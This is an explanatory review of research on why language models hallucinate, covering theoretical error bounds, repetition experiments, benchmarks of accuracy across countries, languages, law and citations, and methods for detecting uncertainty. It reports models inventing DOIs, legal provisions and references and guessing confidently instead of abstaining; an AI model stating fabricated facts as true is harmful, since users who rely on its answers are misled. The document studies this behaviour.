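Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that remembers everything in its training text. For questions that the text never answered, it abstains exactly as often as the text source does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is at most the singleton rate plus a small term, so no proof could raise the lower bound by much. The algorithm also shows why adding some "I don't know" replies to the training text isn't enough to prevent guessing. If writers answer a certain question 90% of the time, but the training text never includes an answer, the algorithm abstains 10% of the time and guesses the other 90%.

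### How high is the bound for birthdays?

Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 0.20, there are 364 wrong dates for each person, and δ is 0. The bound then depends on the number of training examples.

| | 100 million examples | 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Subtract 2/364 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Subtract (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* | 0.015 | 0.118 |
| Lower bound on the error rate | 0.18 | 0.08 |
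| Upper bound for the algorithm that remembers everything | 0.20 | 0.21 |

If the training text contains 100 million statements about birthdays, any calibrated model must give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. With one million statements, the proven minimum falls to 8%, and below about 330,000 the proof guarantees no errors at all above zero. The minimum falls because the proof's allowance for chance grows as the number of statements shrinks, not because less data makes a model more truthful.

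Kalai and colleagues give the 20% as an illustration, not a measurement. The error rate weights each question by how often it appears in the text, so Einstein's birthday counts many times. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people would see an error rate far above the bound. Country capitals, by contrast, appear so often that their singleton rate is close to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that models will get capitals wrong, and they rarely do.

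Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, first posted in 2023. It covers statements a model generates without a prompt, and leaves out abstention. Their bound is the share of facts that appear exactly once, which they call the monofact rate, minus miscalibration and two small terms. They assume that falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true.

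More text lowers the singleton rate, but often slowly, because a larger collection adds new facts that appear only once even as it repeats old ones. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studies text in which item frequencies follow a power law, with a few very common items and many rare ones. If the *i*-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^1.25, ten times as much text reduces the singleton rate to 63% of its original value. With an exponent of 1.5, the rate falls to 46%.

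### Testing the relationship

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experiments on how the singleton rate, miscalibration and hallucination are related. They controlled the singleton rate by repeating some facts more than others.

The first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records that listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 records of its own. The share of generated records that were false rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appeared only once in training, from about 0% when none did to about 50% when all did.

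The figure is 50% rather than 100% because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. The results therefore support the direction of the relationship more than its exact size. Miao and Kearns didn't treat the bound as an equation because they found that the strength of each effect varied too much between models and datasets.

They then deliberately miscalibrated the models. In one experiment with 5,000 training records, they gave extra weight to 312 of them (about 6%), which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. The effect disappeared when they gave every record the same extra weight, because this restored the original relative frequencies.

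For a more realistic test, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower singleton rates again led to fewer hallucinations. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of T5-Small's training, at a singleton rate of about 28%, the model's hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions then stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

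The results were different for the two GPT-2 models. Repeating examples late in training made them hallucinate more, while repeating examples early reduced hallucinations by 8% to 10%. Most current chatbots have the same basic design as GPT-2, so this smaller reduction is probably a better estimate for them, though it is still a large extrapolation.

The 40% figure also needs careful interpretation because Miao and Kearns measured hallucinations in text that the models generated freely. Extra repetition makes a model more likely to write about the repeated facts, which it has learned well. This reduces the share of false statements, but it doesn't help a user who asks about one particular obscure person. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model could start bringing up the repeated facts too often.

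Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, offer a more general explanation of why miscalibration can help. They define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training text. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model that never innovates never hallucinates, and one that does almost certainly hallucinates. Among patternless statements the model hasn't seen, false ones vastly outnumber true ones, and the model has no way to tell them apart. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model moves its probability onto statements it has seen. Das and Srivastava also prove that more training data alone can't remove hallucinations from a model that keeps innovating.

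### Where the theorem doesn't fit real models

Most facts follow some pattern. A person's name gives some clue to their nationality, and their job gives some clue to their age. Kalai and Vempala note that if many people ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn their habits and invent fewer meals. Birthdays have almost no pattern, but for many other facts an informed guess is more likely to be right than the theorem assumes.

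Conversely, models often invent scholarly references, even though the theorem gives almost no reason for them to. Researchers publicise their work, so a typical paper appears on journal websites, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies, and few references should be singletons. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were entirely fabricated. It also cites an investigation that found hallucinated references in nearly 300 papers accepted at major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that non-existent references are more common in fields where authors use language models more.

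This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the models themselves, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text would. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) supports this explanation. In its test on computer science papers, GPT-4.1 gave more accurate references for papers with more citations, but its recall became almost word-perfect only beyond about 1,000 citations. The required output format did not let the model abstain. GPT-4.1 could still get the reference wrong for a paper with 50 citations, which is far from being a singleton.

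The theorem's minimum can be much too low because it covers only facts that never appeared in the training text. Real models have limited capacity, so they also lose facts that appeared several times.

The Is-It-Valid theorem can also cover errors that come from a poor model. If no setting of a model's parameters would classify well, its error rate must be high however much text it learns from. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an old type that predicts each word from only the previous two. One sentence starts "She lost it and was completely out of", and another is the same except that it starts with "He". The possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model sees only "out of" in both cases, so it can't do better than chance, and its misclassification rate is 1/2. For questions with *C* choices and one right answer, the bound becomes

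error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/*C*) × lowest possible misclassification rate

With two choices, the model must be wrong at least half the time. A better model eliminates these errors, but it still can't reliably give a birthday that no document mentions.

Real training text also contains falsehoods, which a base model can repeat. Kalai and colleagues leave these out of their analysis to show that models would hallucinate even without them.

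### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala warn that their theorem does not mean hallucination is inevitable. The theorem applies only to calibrated models. Base models tend to be calibrated, but post-training can change that. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) go much further in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, arguing that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design, training data or prompts.

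The proof uses a technique called diagonalisation. We can number all the models in some list and all the possible inputs, then define the "truth" so that the correct output for input 1 differs from model 1's output, the correct output for input 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one input. A variation of the proof makes each model wrong about infinitely many.

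The argument is valid, but it depends on an unusual definition. Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output for each input and count any other output as a hallucination, so even "I don't know" counts as one unless it is the correct output. They also choose the correct outputs specifically so that the models fail to match them, so the proof gives no reason to expect errors about birthdays or any other real subject.

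A system that can say "I don't know" does not have to state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues show this by describing a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything outside its fixed range. The program would be a poor chatbot, but it never hallucinates if its database is correct.

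Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) still make the stronger claim in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They repeat the diagonal argument and add one based on the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. But their theorem allows the model to output only 0 or 1, so it can't abstain. They correctly describe a refusal to answer as a sign of incompleteness, but a model that refuses hasn't stated anything false.

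Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept Xu and colleagues' definition but reject the practical conclusion. An infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, there are infinitely many possible questions longer than a million words, but almost nobody asks one. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. This result helps little with rare subjects, because they lack enough good data.

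A model that abstains on every question avoids false answers but is useless. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how many questions a program can answer if it must never be wrong. For some mathematical theories, any program that always replies with "yes", "no" or an abstention must abstain or be wrong on some statements that the theory can prove or disprove. Simpler theories don't have this limit, and neither does a finite list of birthdays, since a lookup table can hold every answer. For rare subjects, the obstacle is missing or poorly remembered information. The better a model can tell which answers it lacks, the fewer correct answers it must give up to avoid false ones.

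## Which regions, languages and specialist topics are worst affected?

People have written far more about some parts of the world than others, so whole countries and languages can be rare subjects. Because most training text is private, outsiders can't measure what share of it comes from Africa or South America, but public sources give a rough idea.

*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) collects events from Wikipedia's year-by-year pages for 22 countries and the world, covering 2015 to April 2025. It includes only the 17,370 events for which the researchers could still download a cited source.

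| Countries | Events | Share of all events |
|---|---|---|
| United States and United Kingdom | 7,470 | 43% |
| Brazil, Argentina and Colombia | 787 | 4.5% |
| Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of Congo | 562 | 3.2% |

The three African countries have more people than the US and the UK combined. The counts also depend on how thoroughly volunteers keep each list, so wealth doesn't fully explain the differences. Indonesia has 1,339 events, about five times as many as France.

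Languages differ even more. English Wikipedia has over 7 million articles. Sindhi, which more than 30 million people speak, has about 18,000.

### Countries

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024), an early test, asked 20 models from 2023 for nearly every country's figures on 11 World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment and access to electricity. Each model got 2,225 questions.

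The error for each answer is the difference between the model's number and the true one, divided by the larger of the two. An exact answer scores 0, and a very wrong one scores close to 1. If the true figure is 100, answers of 54 and 185 both score 0.46.

The average error was 0.32 for North America, 0.32 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.46 for sub-Saharan Africa. It rose steadily as income fell, from 0.35 for high-income countries to 0.48 for low-income ones. Every model did worse on some regions than others, and 75% of the models did worst on sub-Saharan Africa.

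The questions were worded the same way for every country, but they weren't equally hard. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model can answer "100%" without knowing anything about the country. The error measure also gives a worse score for the same size of mistake when the true number is small. If a country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, an answer of 0.2 gets an error score of 0.5. If another emits 14 tonnes, an answer of 14.1 gets less than 0.01. Carbon dioxide emissions were among the statistics with the largest regional differences, so the measure probably exaggerates the gap between regions. It can't explain the whole gap, because the regions came out in much the same order for most of the other statistics.

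Poor official statistics may also widen the gap. Organisations sometimes publish different figures for the same country, so a model that correctly recalls a United Nations estimate can still score badly when its answer is checked against the World Bank's.

The World Bank publishes its data for every country, and Moayeri and colleagues think many models probably trained on it. If so, the training text included the African figures. Fewer other documents may have repeated them, which would fit the link between repetition and recall, but the experiment didn't test this. In 650 answers, the models mentioned the World Bank, usually as if it were their source. Those answers had an average error of 0.47, so mentioning the World Bank didn't mean an answer was accurate.

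Almeida and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on the events they collected. DeepSeek-V3 used each event's cited source to write one question about it in English, then graded the answers. Its grades matched a person's in 88.5% of 200 cases. For 12 of the 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, and the Democratic Republic of Congo was among the worst affected.

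Some of that gap comes from how recent the events are. Of the Congolese questions, 78% concern events from 2023 to 2025, compared with 31% of the American ones, and six of the nine models stopped training in 2023. On questions about events before 2023, which all the models could have read about, nine countries were still at least 20 points behind the US, and the largest gap was 40 points. But this restriction leaves only 31 questions about Congo, so the figures for individual countries are imprecise.

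On these older events, accuracy rose with a country's GDP (a rank correlation of 0.73) but hardly at all with its population (0.15). The amount written about a country seems to matter more than its population.

The regional gap also appears in models from 2026. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of at least three items. One question asks which Bruno Mars songs were nominated for a choreography award between 2010 and 2024, with Mars as both performer and choreographer. The F1 score combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model listed. If the right answer has four items and a model lists five, two of them correct, those shares are 40% and 50%, and the F1 score is 44%.

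Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 60.7%. Among models that answered without an extended reasoning stage, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 36.5%. Models from every family did best on the Americas and Europe, and worst on Africa and Asia.

South America's strong result is odd, given how little of the web seems to cover it. The choice of questions may explain this. The question writers looked for popular subjects, and 78% of the questions concern North America, leaving only about 2,000 for all the other continents. The few South American questions may be about unusually famous subjects. If so, the result is weak evidence of how accurately models answer questions about an ordinary South American town or politician.

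### Local facts in a well-covered country

Many local facts are rare, even in the United States. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested 13 models on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. The questions came from census and other official data, local news and local Reddit forums.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model without web search, answered 52.5% of the non-numerical questions correctly, but only 12.8% of the numerical ones, such as a county's median household income. A numerical answer had to be within 2% of the true figure, so a reasonable estimate usually counted as wrong.

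Gao and colleagues conclude that current models struggle with numbers tied to places because their design is poorly suited to them, not simply because they lack the knowledge. The evidence for this is weak because the researchers didn't measure how often each fact appears in training text. A county's cropland fertilisation rate may appear in only one official table, and a model would struggle to recall a number that rare even if it weren't tied to a place. The researchers also argue that larger models don't reliably do better. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy on non-numerical questions was 22.9% for the smallest model and 27.3% for the largest, but the models in between did slightly better than the largest.

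The headline results combine urban, suburban and rural counties. They show that models lack many local facts, but not that rural counties fare worse.

### Asking about a place and asking in its language

A question about Ethiopia tests what a model can recall about the country, and asking it in Amharic rather than English also tests how well the model handles Amharic. To separate the two, Almeida and colleagues translated their questions about 16 countries into a main or official language of each.

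For 10 of the 16, the average difference in accuracy was less than 3%. Accuracy fell sharply in only two languages, Amharic and Tok Pisin, which is widely spoken in Papua New Guinea. Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better in the local languages than in English. The large gaps between countries also appeared when the questions were in English, so a poor grasp of the local language can't explain them. For most of these countries, the subject of the question mattered much more than its language.

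Most models did no better on questions about local events when asked in the local language. This counts against another possible explanation, that a model has learned a fact in one language and can't recall it in another.

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, compared 30 languages using questions that call for long answers. They put 51,133 questions to 11 open models with at most 9 billion parameters each. GPT-4 wrote the questions from articles in each language's Wikipedia, and a separate detector model compared each answer with the article and marked the hallucinated parts.

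The detector makes mistakes, so the researchers corrected for them:

hallucination rate = (*P* × *H*) / (*R* × *N*)

*H* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the detector marked, and *N* is the total number of tokens in the answers. *P* is the share of marked tokens that are hallucinated, and *R* is the share of all hallucinated tokens that the detector marked. Suppose it marks 100 tokens out of 1,000, with *P* at 80% and *R* at 50%. About 80 of the marked tokens are hallucinated, and the detector has missed another 80, so the rate is 160 out of 1,000, or 16%.

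The models wrote longer answers in languages with more training text, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total. But once Obaid ul Islam and colleagues adjusted for length, the hallucination rate did not correlate with the size of a language's Wikipedia or with its share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Sindhi had the lowest rate, at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.8%.

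This doesn't mean that the models knew as much in Sindhi as in English. The questions came from different Wikipedias, so they covered different subjects. The researchers also used only articles that were fairly long and had enough edits by different people, which excludes the shortest and least-edited articles in a small Wikipedia. The rate measures only whether an answer is true, so a short answer that leaves out most of the facts can score well.

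The correction may also work less well for some languages. People checked the detector's results in only five: Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. For the others, including Sindhi, *P* and *R* were estimated from errors that GPT-4 inserted on purpose. If natural errors in Sindhi are harder to detect than inserted ones, the true rate is higher than 5.8%.

Other studies did find more hallucination in languages with less text. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, asked models for biographies in 19 languages and found that rates varied, especially between languages with a lot of text and those with little. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five models in English, German, Danish and Icelandic and found higher rates in languages with less text, particularly Icelandic. The smallest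 model, Qwen3-0.6B, hallucinated at least once in up to 60% of its Icelandic answers.

That 60% is a share of answers, so it isn't comparable with the 5.8% for Sindhi, which is a share of tokens. If 5% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one false claim. With 20 claims, the chance is 64%. Counting answers that contain errors therefore makes a model look worse in languages where it writes longer answers.

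The two kinds of study don't settle whether less text in a language leads to more false statements. The translated questions are better evidence because they cover the same subjects in each language. Their results suggest that models are much less accurate in the languages with the least text, but that accuracy changes little in the rest.

Vague answers can easily distort such measurements. For example, in *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026) asked models 99 questions in Burmese about mpox, a viral disease. A classifier decided whether each reply followed from the reference answer, contradicted it or did neither, and only contradictions counted as hallucinations.

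SeaLLM, a small model built for South-East Asian languages, had a rate of about 5% with the simplest prompt, compared with 8% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. But 40% to 50% of SeaLLM's replies were very generic. Such replies contain few claims that could contradict anything, so they lower the rate without helping the user.

In a second test, the models answered 50 questions in Armenian without any supporting text. The measured rates were 32% for Llama 3.1 70B, 42% for Gemini 2.5 and 56% for HyGPT, an Armenian model. These figures are unreliable. When people checked Llama's answers, they judged 11 true that the classifier had labelled contradictions, and 11 false that it had accepted. Trivedi and colleagues didn't run the same tests in English, so the results can't show how much worse the models do in Burmese or Armenian than in English.

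### Law

Laws suit this kind of comparison because people in different places have similar legal problems with different right answers. Dahl and colleagues had already found in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) that chatbots often misstate the law, and that their accuracy on US cases varies between the regional divisions of the federal courts.

Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to three countries in *Place Matters*. They took 100 problems from a Reddit legal advice forum, covering housing, employment, family matters, crime and traffic, and removed anything that revealed the location. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about each problem as if it had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it.

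Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers kept its most frequent reply. Two lawyers then compared the summaries with the actual provisions. A hallucination counted as minor if the summary was mostly right but, for example, referred to a neighbouring subsection, and as major if the error was worse than that.

| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination | 45% | 55% | 61% |
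| Major hallucination | 24% | 37% | 46% |
| Any hallucination, leaving out replies that no written law applied | 50% | 61% | 68% |

Only 0.5% of replies cited a law that didn't exist. Usually the models named a real law, but cited a provision that didn't exist or described it wrongly. When asked about a defendant in Sydney who flees before the final court date, one model cited section 176(1) of a real New South Wales law and stated that it lets a court issue an arrest warrant. The section is actually about offenders who challenge the information behind a decision to revoke their parole. A user who checked only that the law exists would miss the error.

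The Australian results also differ between national and state law. Hallucinations appeared in 39% of the replies that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies nationwide, and in all 32 replies that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in New South Wales. Curran and colleagues suggest that a law that applies to more people has more web pages written about it, and so more training text. California, for example, has 39 million people, compared with 8 million in New South Wales.

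London doesn't fit this explanation well. English law applies to about 60 million people, more than California's, yet the models made more errors about it. The way each place organises its laws may matter too. California gathers much of its law into a few large codes, so the replies about Los Angeles cited only 37 different laws, while those about London cited 78. Each English law may therefore appear less often in training text. The researchers had no access to that text, so they couldn't test either explanation.

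The study tested models in late 2024, and current models may do much better. It covers three large, English-speaking cities, so it can't show how models handle the law of a small country with its own language.

### References and researchers

Scholarly articles usually have a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that leads to the article online. *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication* (2025) tested the models GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3. The researchers asked each model for 20 real articles, with DOIs, on how people in a certain country seek, use or share information. They repeated this with five versions of the prompt for each of ten countries, received 3,451 references, and looked up the DOIs in Crossref, a large DOI registry.

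Based on the sample sizes, about 64% of the DOIs were invalid. The figure was about 48% for the UK and 50% for South Korea, but over 80% for India and Bangladesh. For Bangladesh, nearly all of Gemini's DOIs were invalid. The false references looked complete because nearly every reference for every country had an author, title, year, journal and DOI.

Invalid DOIs were also more common for articles supposedly published in 2020 or later. For the richer countries, the share rose from about half for earlier articles to between 65% and 75% for later ones. For the poorer countries, it rose from around 70% to about 80%.

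An invalid DOI doesn't prove that the article is invented. Many journals in poorer countries don't register DOIs. The paper cites a check of the *Kenya Eye Health Journal*, which found that 45% of the references had no DOI. Even if a model correctly recalled such an article, the prompt pushed it to supply a DOI that had never existed. Crossref also isn't the only agency that registers DOIs, so a lookup there can miss a valid one. These problems probably widen the measured gap between countries.

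The researchers also didn't check whether a working DOI led to the article the model had named, so a real DOI attached to an invented title counted as valid. They included no low-income countries, where the results might have been even worse. The choice of model affected the rate somewhat more than a country's income did.

In *Remembering Unequally*, Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025) asked DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8x7B to name 1,596 researchers' co-authors. The researchers came from ten disciplines and eight regions, half from the most cited quarter of their group and half from the least cited quarter. The score was the share of a researcher's known co-authors whose surnames appeared in the model's list.

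All three models did better on the highly cited researchers, with scores that differed by roughly a factor of two. The gap wasn't statistically significant in clinical medicine, in sub-Saharan Africa with DeepSeek R1, or in North Africa with Mixtral.

Kalhor and Mashhadi read these exceptions as signs of more balanced training text, but the gap would also disappear if a model recalled the co-authors of famous African researchers as poorly as those of less famous ones. The test could also easily miss a real difference, because it included only about 200 researchers per region.

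The score also rewards long lists, because it counts correct names and ignores wrong ones. The matching is loose enough to accept "Cheng" for "Chen", which probably raises the scores of researchers whose co-authors have short, similar surnames.

### Do wrong answers favour better-known places and people?

Lower accuracy on poorer countries doesn't show in which direction the answers are wrong. The WorldBench error measure, for example, treats a figure that is too high the same as one that is too low, so it can't show whether models make poor countries look poorer than they are or more like rich ones.

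Overshadowing, in which a common fact displaces a rare one, would push wrong answers towards famous places and people. Kalhor and Mashhadi cite related evidence from their earlier work, in which models listed researchers' co-authors. The lists contained too many White and Asian names compared with real records, and were more accurate for researchers from those groups. This is consistent with a bias towards the people who appear most often in training text, but it doesn't link any particular error to a better-known person.

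The Sydney example from the legal test points to another kind of error, in which the model attached a plausible rule about arrest warrants to a section on something else. A researcher could look for overshadowing by checking whether wrong answers about Sydney match the law of California or England, but Curran and colleagues didn't report doing this.

### Did the models guess or abstain?

A low score can come from false answers or from refusals, and most of these studies make it hard to tell which.

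| Study | What happened to replies without an answer |
|---|---|
| Moayeri and colleagues | The prompt told models to give only a number. The researchers left out the 11% of replies that yielded no usable number. |
| Almeida and colleagues | A refusal lowered accuracy as much as a wrong answer did. |
| Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran | An abstention earned nothing, just like a list made up entirely of inventions. |
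| Curran and colleagues | Models could reply that no written law applied, which they did about 10% of the time. In eight cases where Gemini mostly refused, the researchers graded its next most common reply. |
| *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication* | The prompt demanded 20 references. Missing ones didn't affect the rate. |
| Kalhor and Mashhadi | The researchers removed refusals, along with lists that had no support in real records. |

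Models often guessed under these conditions, but the prompts and scoring did little to encourage any other response. The results can't show how often the same models would answer "I don't know" if a user told them this was acceptable.

In the DOI test, the number of references didn't vary by country. Three of the models supplied close to 20 each time, and Gemini averaged 11. If the models had held back when they knew less, the lists for Bangladesh should have been shorter than those for the UK. In the Armenian test, the checkers recorded only one "does not know" among 50 replies from Llama, and one from Gemini. HyGPT, which had the highest measured hallucination rate, gave seven.

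In other cases, models did abstain. When Almeida and colleagues asked questions in languages other than English, Qwen2-72B lost more accuracy than any other model, largely because it refused to answer more often. Most of the models also refused more questions about events from 2023 or later, near or after the end of their training.

The numerical county questions give the clearest comparison. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, lacked nearly all the facts and had the same accuracy, 6.2%. But GPT-4o answered only 39.8% of the questions and declined the rest, while GPT-4.1 answered them all. As a result, GPT-4.1 was wrong on about 94% of the questions and GPT-4o on no more than 37%.

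*Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) recorded even fewer attempts to answer. Hung asked Llama 3 8B for eight statistics about AI, such as private investment and the number of patents, in each of 213 countries and territories. The model gave a figure in 11.4% of its 1,704 replies and said it didn't have the data in 44.0%. Another 43.8% were vague, with general remarks about the country or advice on where to look. In the remaining 0.7%, the model disputed the question, for example by replying that Afghanistan was a country and not a computer when asked about its peak computing speed.

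Hung treats the refusals as a failure that mainly affects poorer countries. Of the 30 places with the most refusals, 18 are in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean. But each place had only eight questions, so a single reply could change its rank considerably. Angola is among both the 30 places with the most refusals and the 20 with the most figures.

The questions also asked for 2025 values, but Llama 3 came out in April 2024. Its training text can't have contained the right figure for any country, rich or poor, so admitting ignorance was the correct reply. Hung didn't check the 11.4% of replies that gave a figure, but at best they were forecasts or lucky guesses.

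## Can a model tell that it does not know?

A model can abstain at the right times only if something in it differs between questions whose answers it can recall and questions whose answers it would have to invent. The simplest way to look for this difference is to ask the model whether it knows the answer.

### Asking the model to rate its answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models of up to 52 billion parameters could judge their own answers. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They used the probability that the model gave to "(A)", which they called P(True), as its rating of the answer.

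With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers overall. Showing the model five of its answers before asking about one of them also helped.

In a second experiment, the model had to predict, before answering a question, whether it would get it right. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, then trained an extra output to predict how many were right. They measured success with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one it can't. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect signal.

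| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Short Python programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The ability to rank questions carried over only partly to new tasks, and calibration carried over worse. On story completion, the trivia-trained predictor gave low scores to almost every question, so a rule such as "answer if the score is above 50%" would have made the model abstain on many questions it could answer.

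The score might only reflect how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predictor was somewhat better at predicting its own model's knowledge than the other's, so the score partly reflects what the particular model knows. But these models are more than four years old, and the test covered new kinds of task rather than rarer subjects.

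The 52-billion-parameter model already showed signs of trouble with abstaining. When "none of the above" replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions, the model chose it too rarely, even after seeing examples.

### Asking the same question ten times

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts. This disagreement is a sign that the model was generating a new plausible date each time, because it should have repeated a date it had firmly stored.

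Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. They sample ten answers, and a second model groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "3 July" and "July 3rd" form one group. In the simpler version of the method, which needs only the text of the answers, the semantic entropy is

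entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all groups.

Suppose a model gives ten birthdays for an obscure researcher. Three replies mean 3 July, two mean 15 June, and the other five are all different dates. The entropy is

−(0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.36 + 0.32 + 1.15 = 1.83

If a model is asked for Einstein's birthday ten times and answers 14 March every time, the entropy of its answers is 0. If one of the ten answers is a different date, the entropy is 0.33. If no two answers agree, it reaches its highest possible value, ln 10, or 2.30. A system could decline to answer whenever the entropy is above, say, 1.

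If the system counted wordings instead of grouping answers by meaning, ten different wordings of Einstein's birthday would give an entropy of 2.30, even though the date was the same in all of them.

Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and are now old.

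Farquhar and colleagues also ran a small test in which GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little else about them online. The researchers extracted 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared the claim with three new answers to each question. Semantic entropy separated true claims from false ones better than either P(True) or asking the model if the claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly more accurate only after the system had rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims.

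Disagreement between a model's answers can't reveal an error that it repeats every time. If GPT-4 always attributes the 1996 *Choke* to Chuck Palahniuk, the entropy is 0 even though the answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations.

The system can also group answers wrongly. In one of their examples, some answers gave a launch date as 1 October 1998 and another gave only 1998. The system put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, point out that the groups can also depend on the order in which the system compares the answers. Their version lets an answer belong partly to several groups, and they report steadier estimates from small samples. It still measures disagreement, so it can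 miss a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) uses agreement between a model's sampled answers to set an abstention rule with a mathematical limit on the error rate. Such guarantees depend on the calibration questions resembling the later ones, which is a problem for rare subjects. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, a study of rare diseases, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that a rule of this type did not meet its guaranteed error rate on diseases absent from the calibration data.

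### The "can't answer" circuit

Other researchers have looked for the signal in a model's internal activity. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They broke its activity down into features, patterns that respond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features led to a reply.

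One test question was which sport Michael Batkin plays. No well-known athlete has that name. When given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". When asked the question as a chatbot, it replied that it was sorry but couldn't find a record of him.

The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. These are activated by features that respond to almost any exchange between a user and the assistant, so the circuit seems to refuse by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

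Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the features directly. When they switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, and in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

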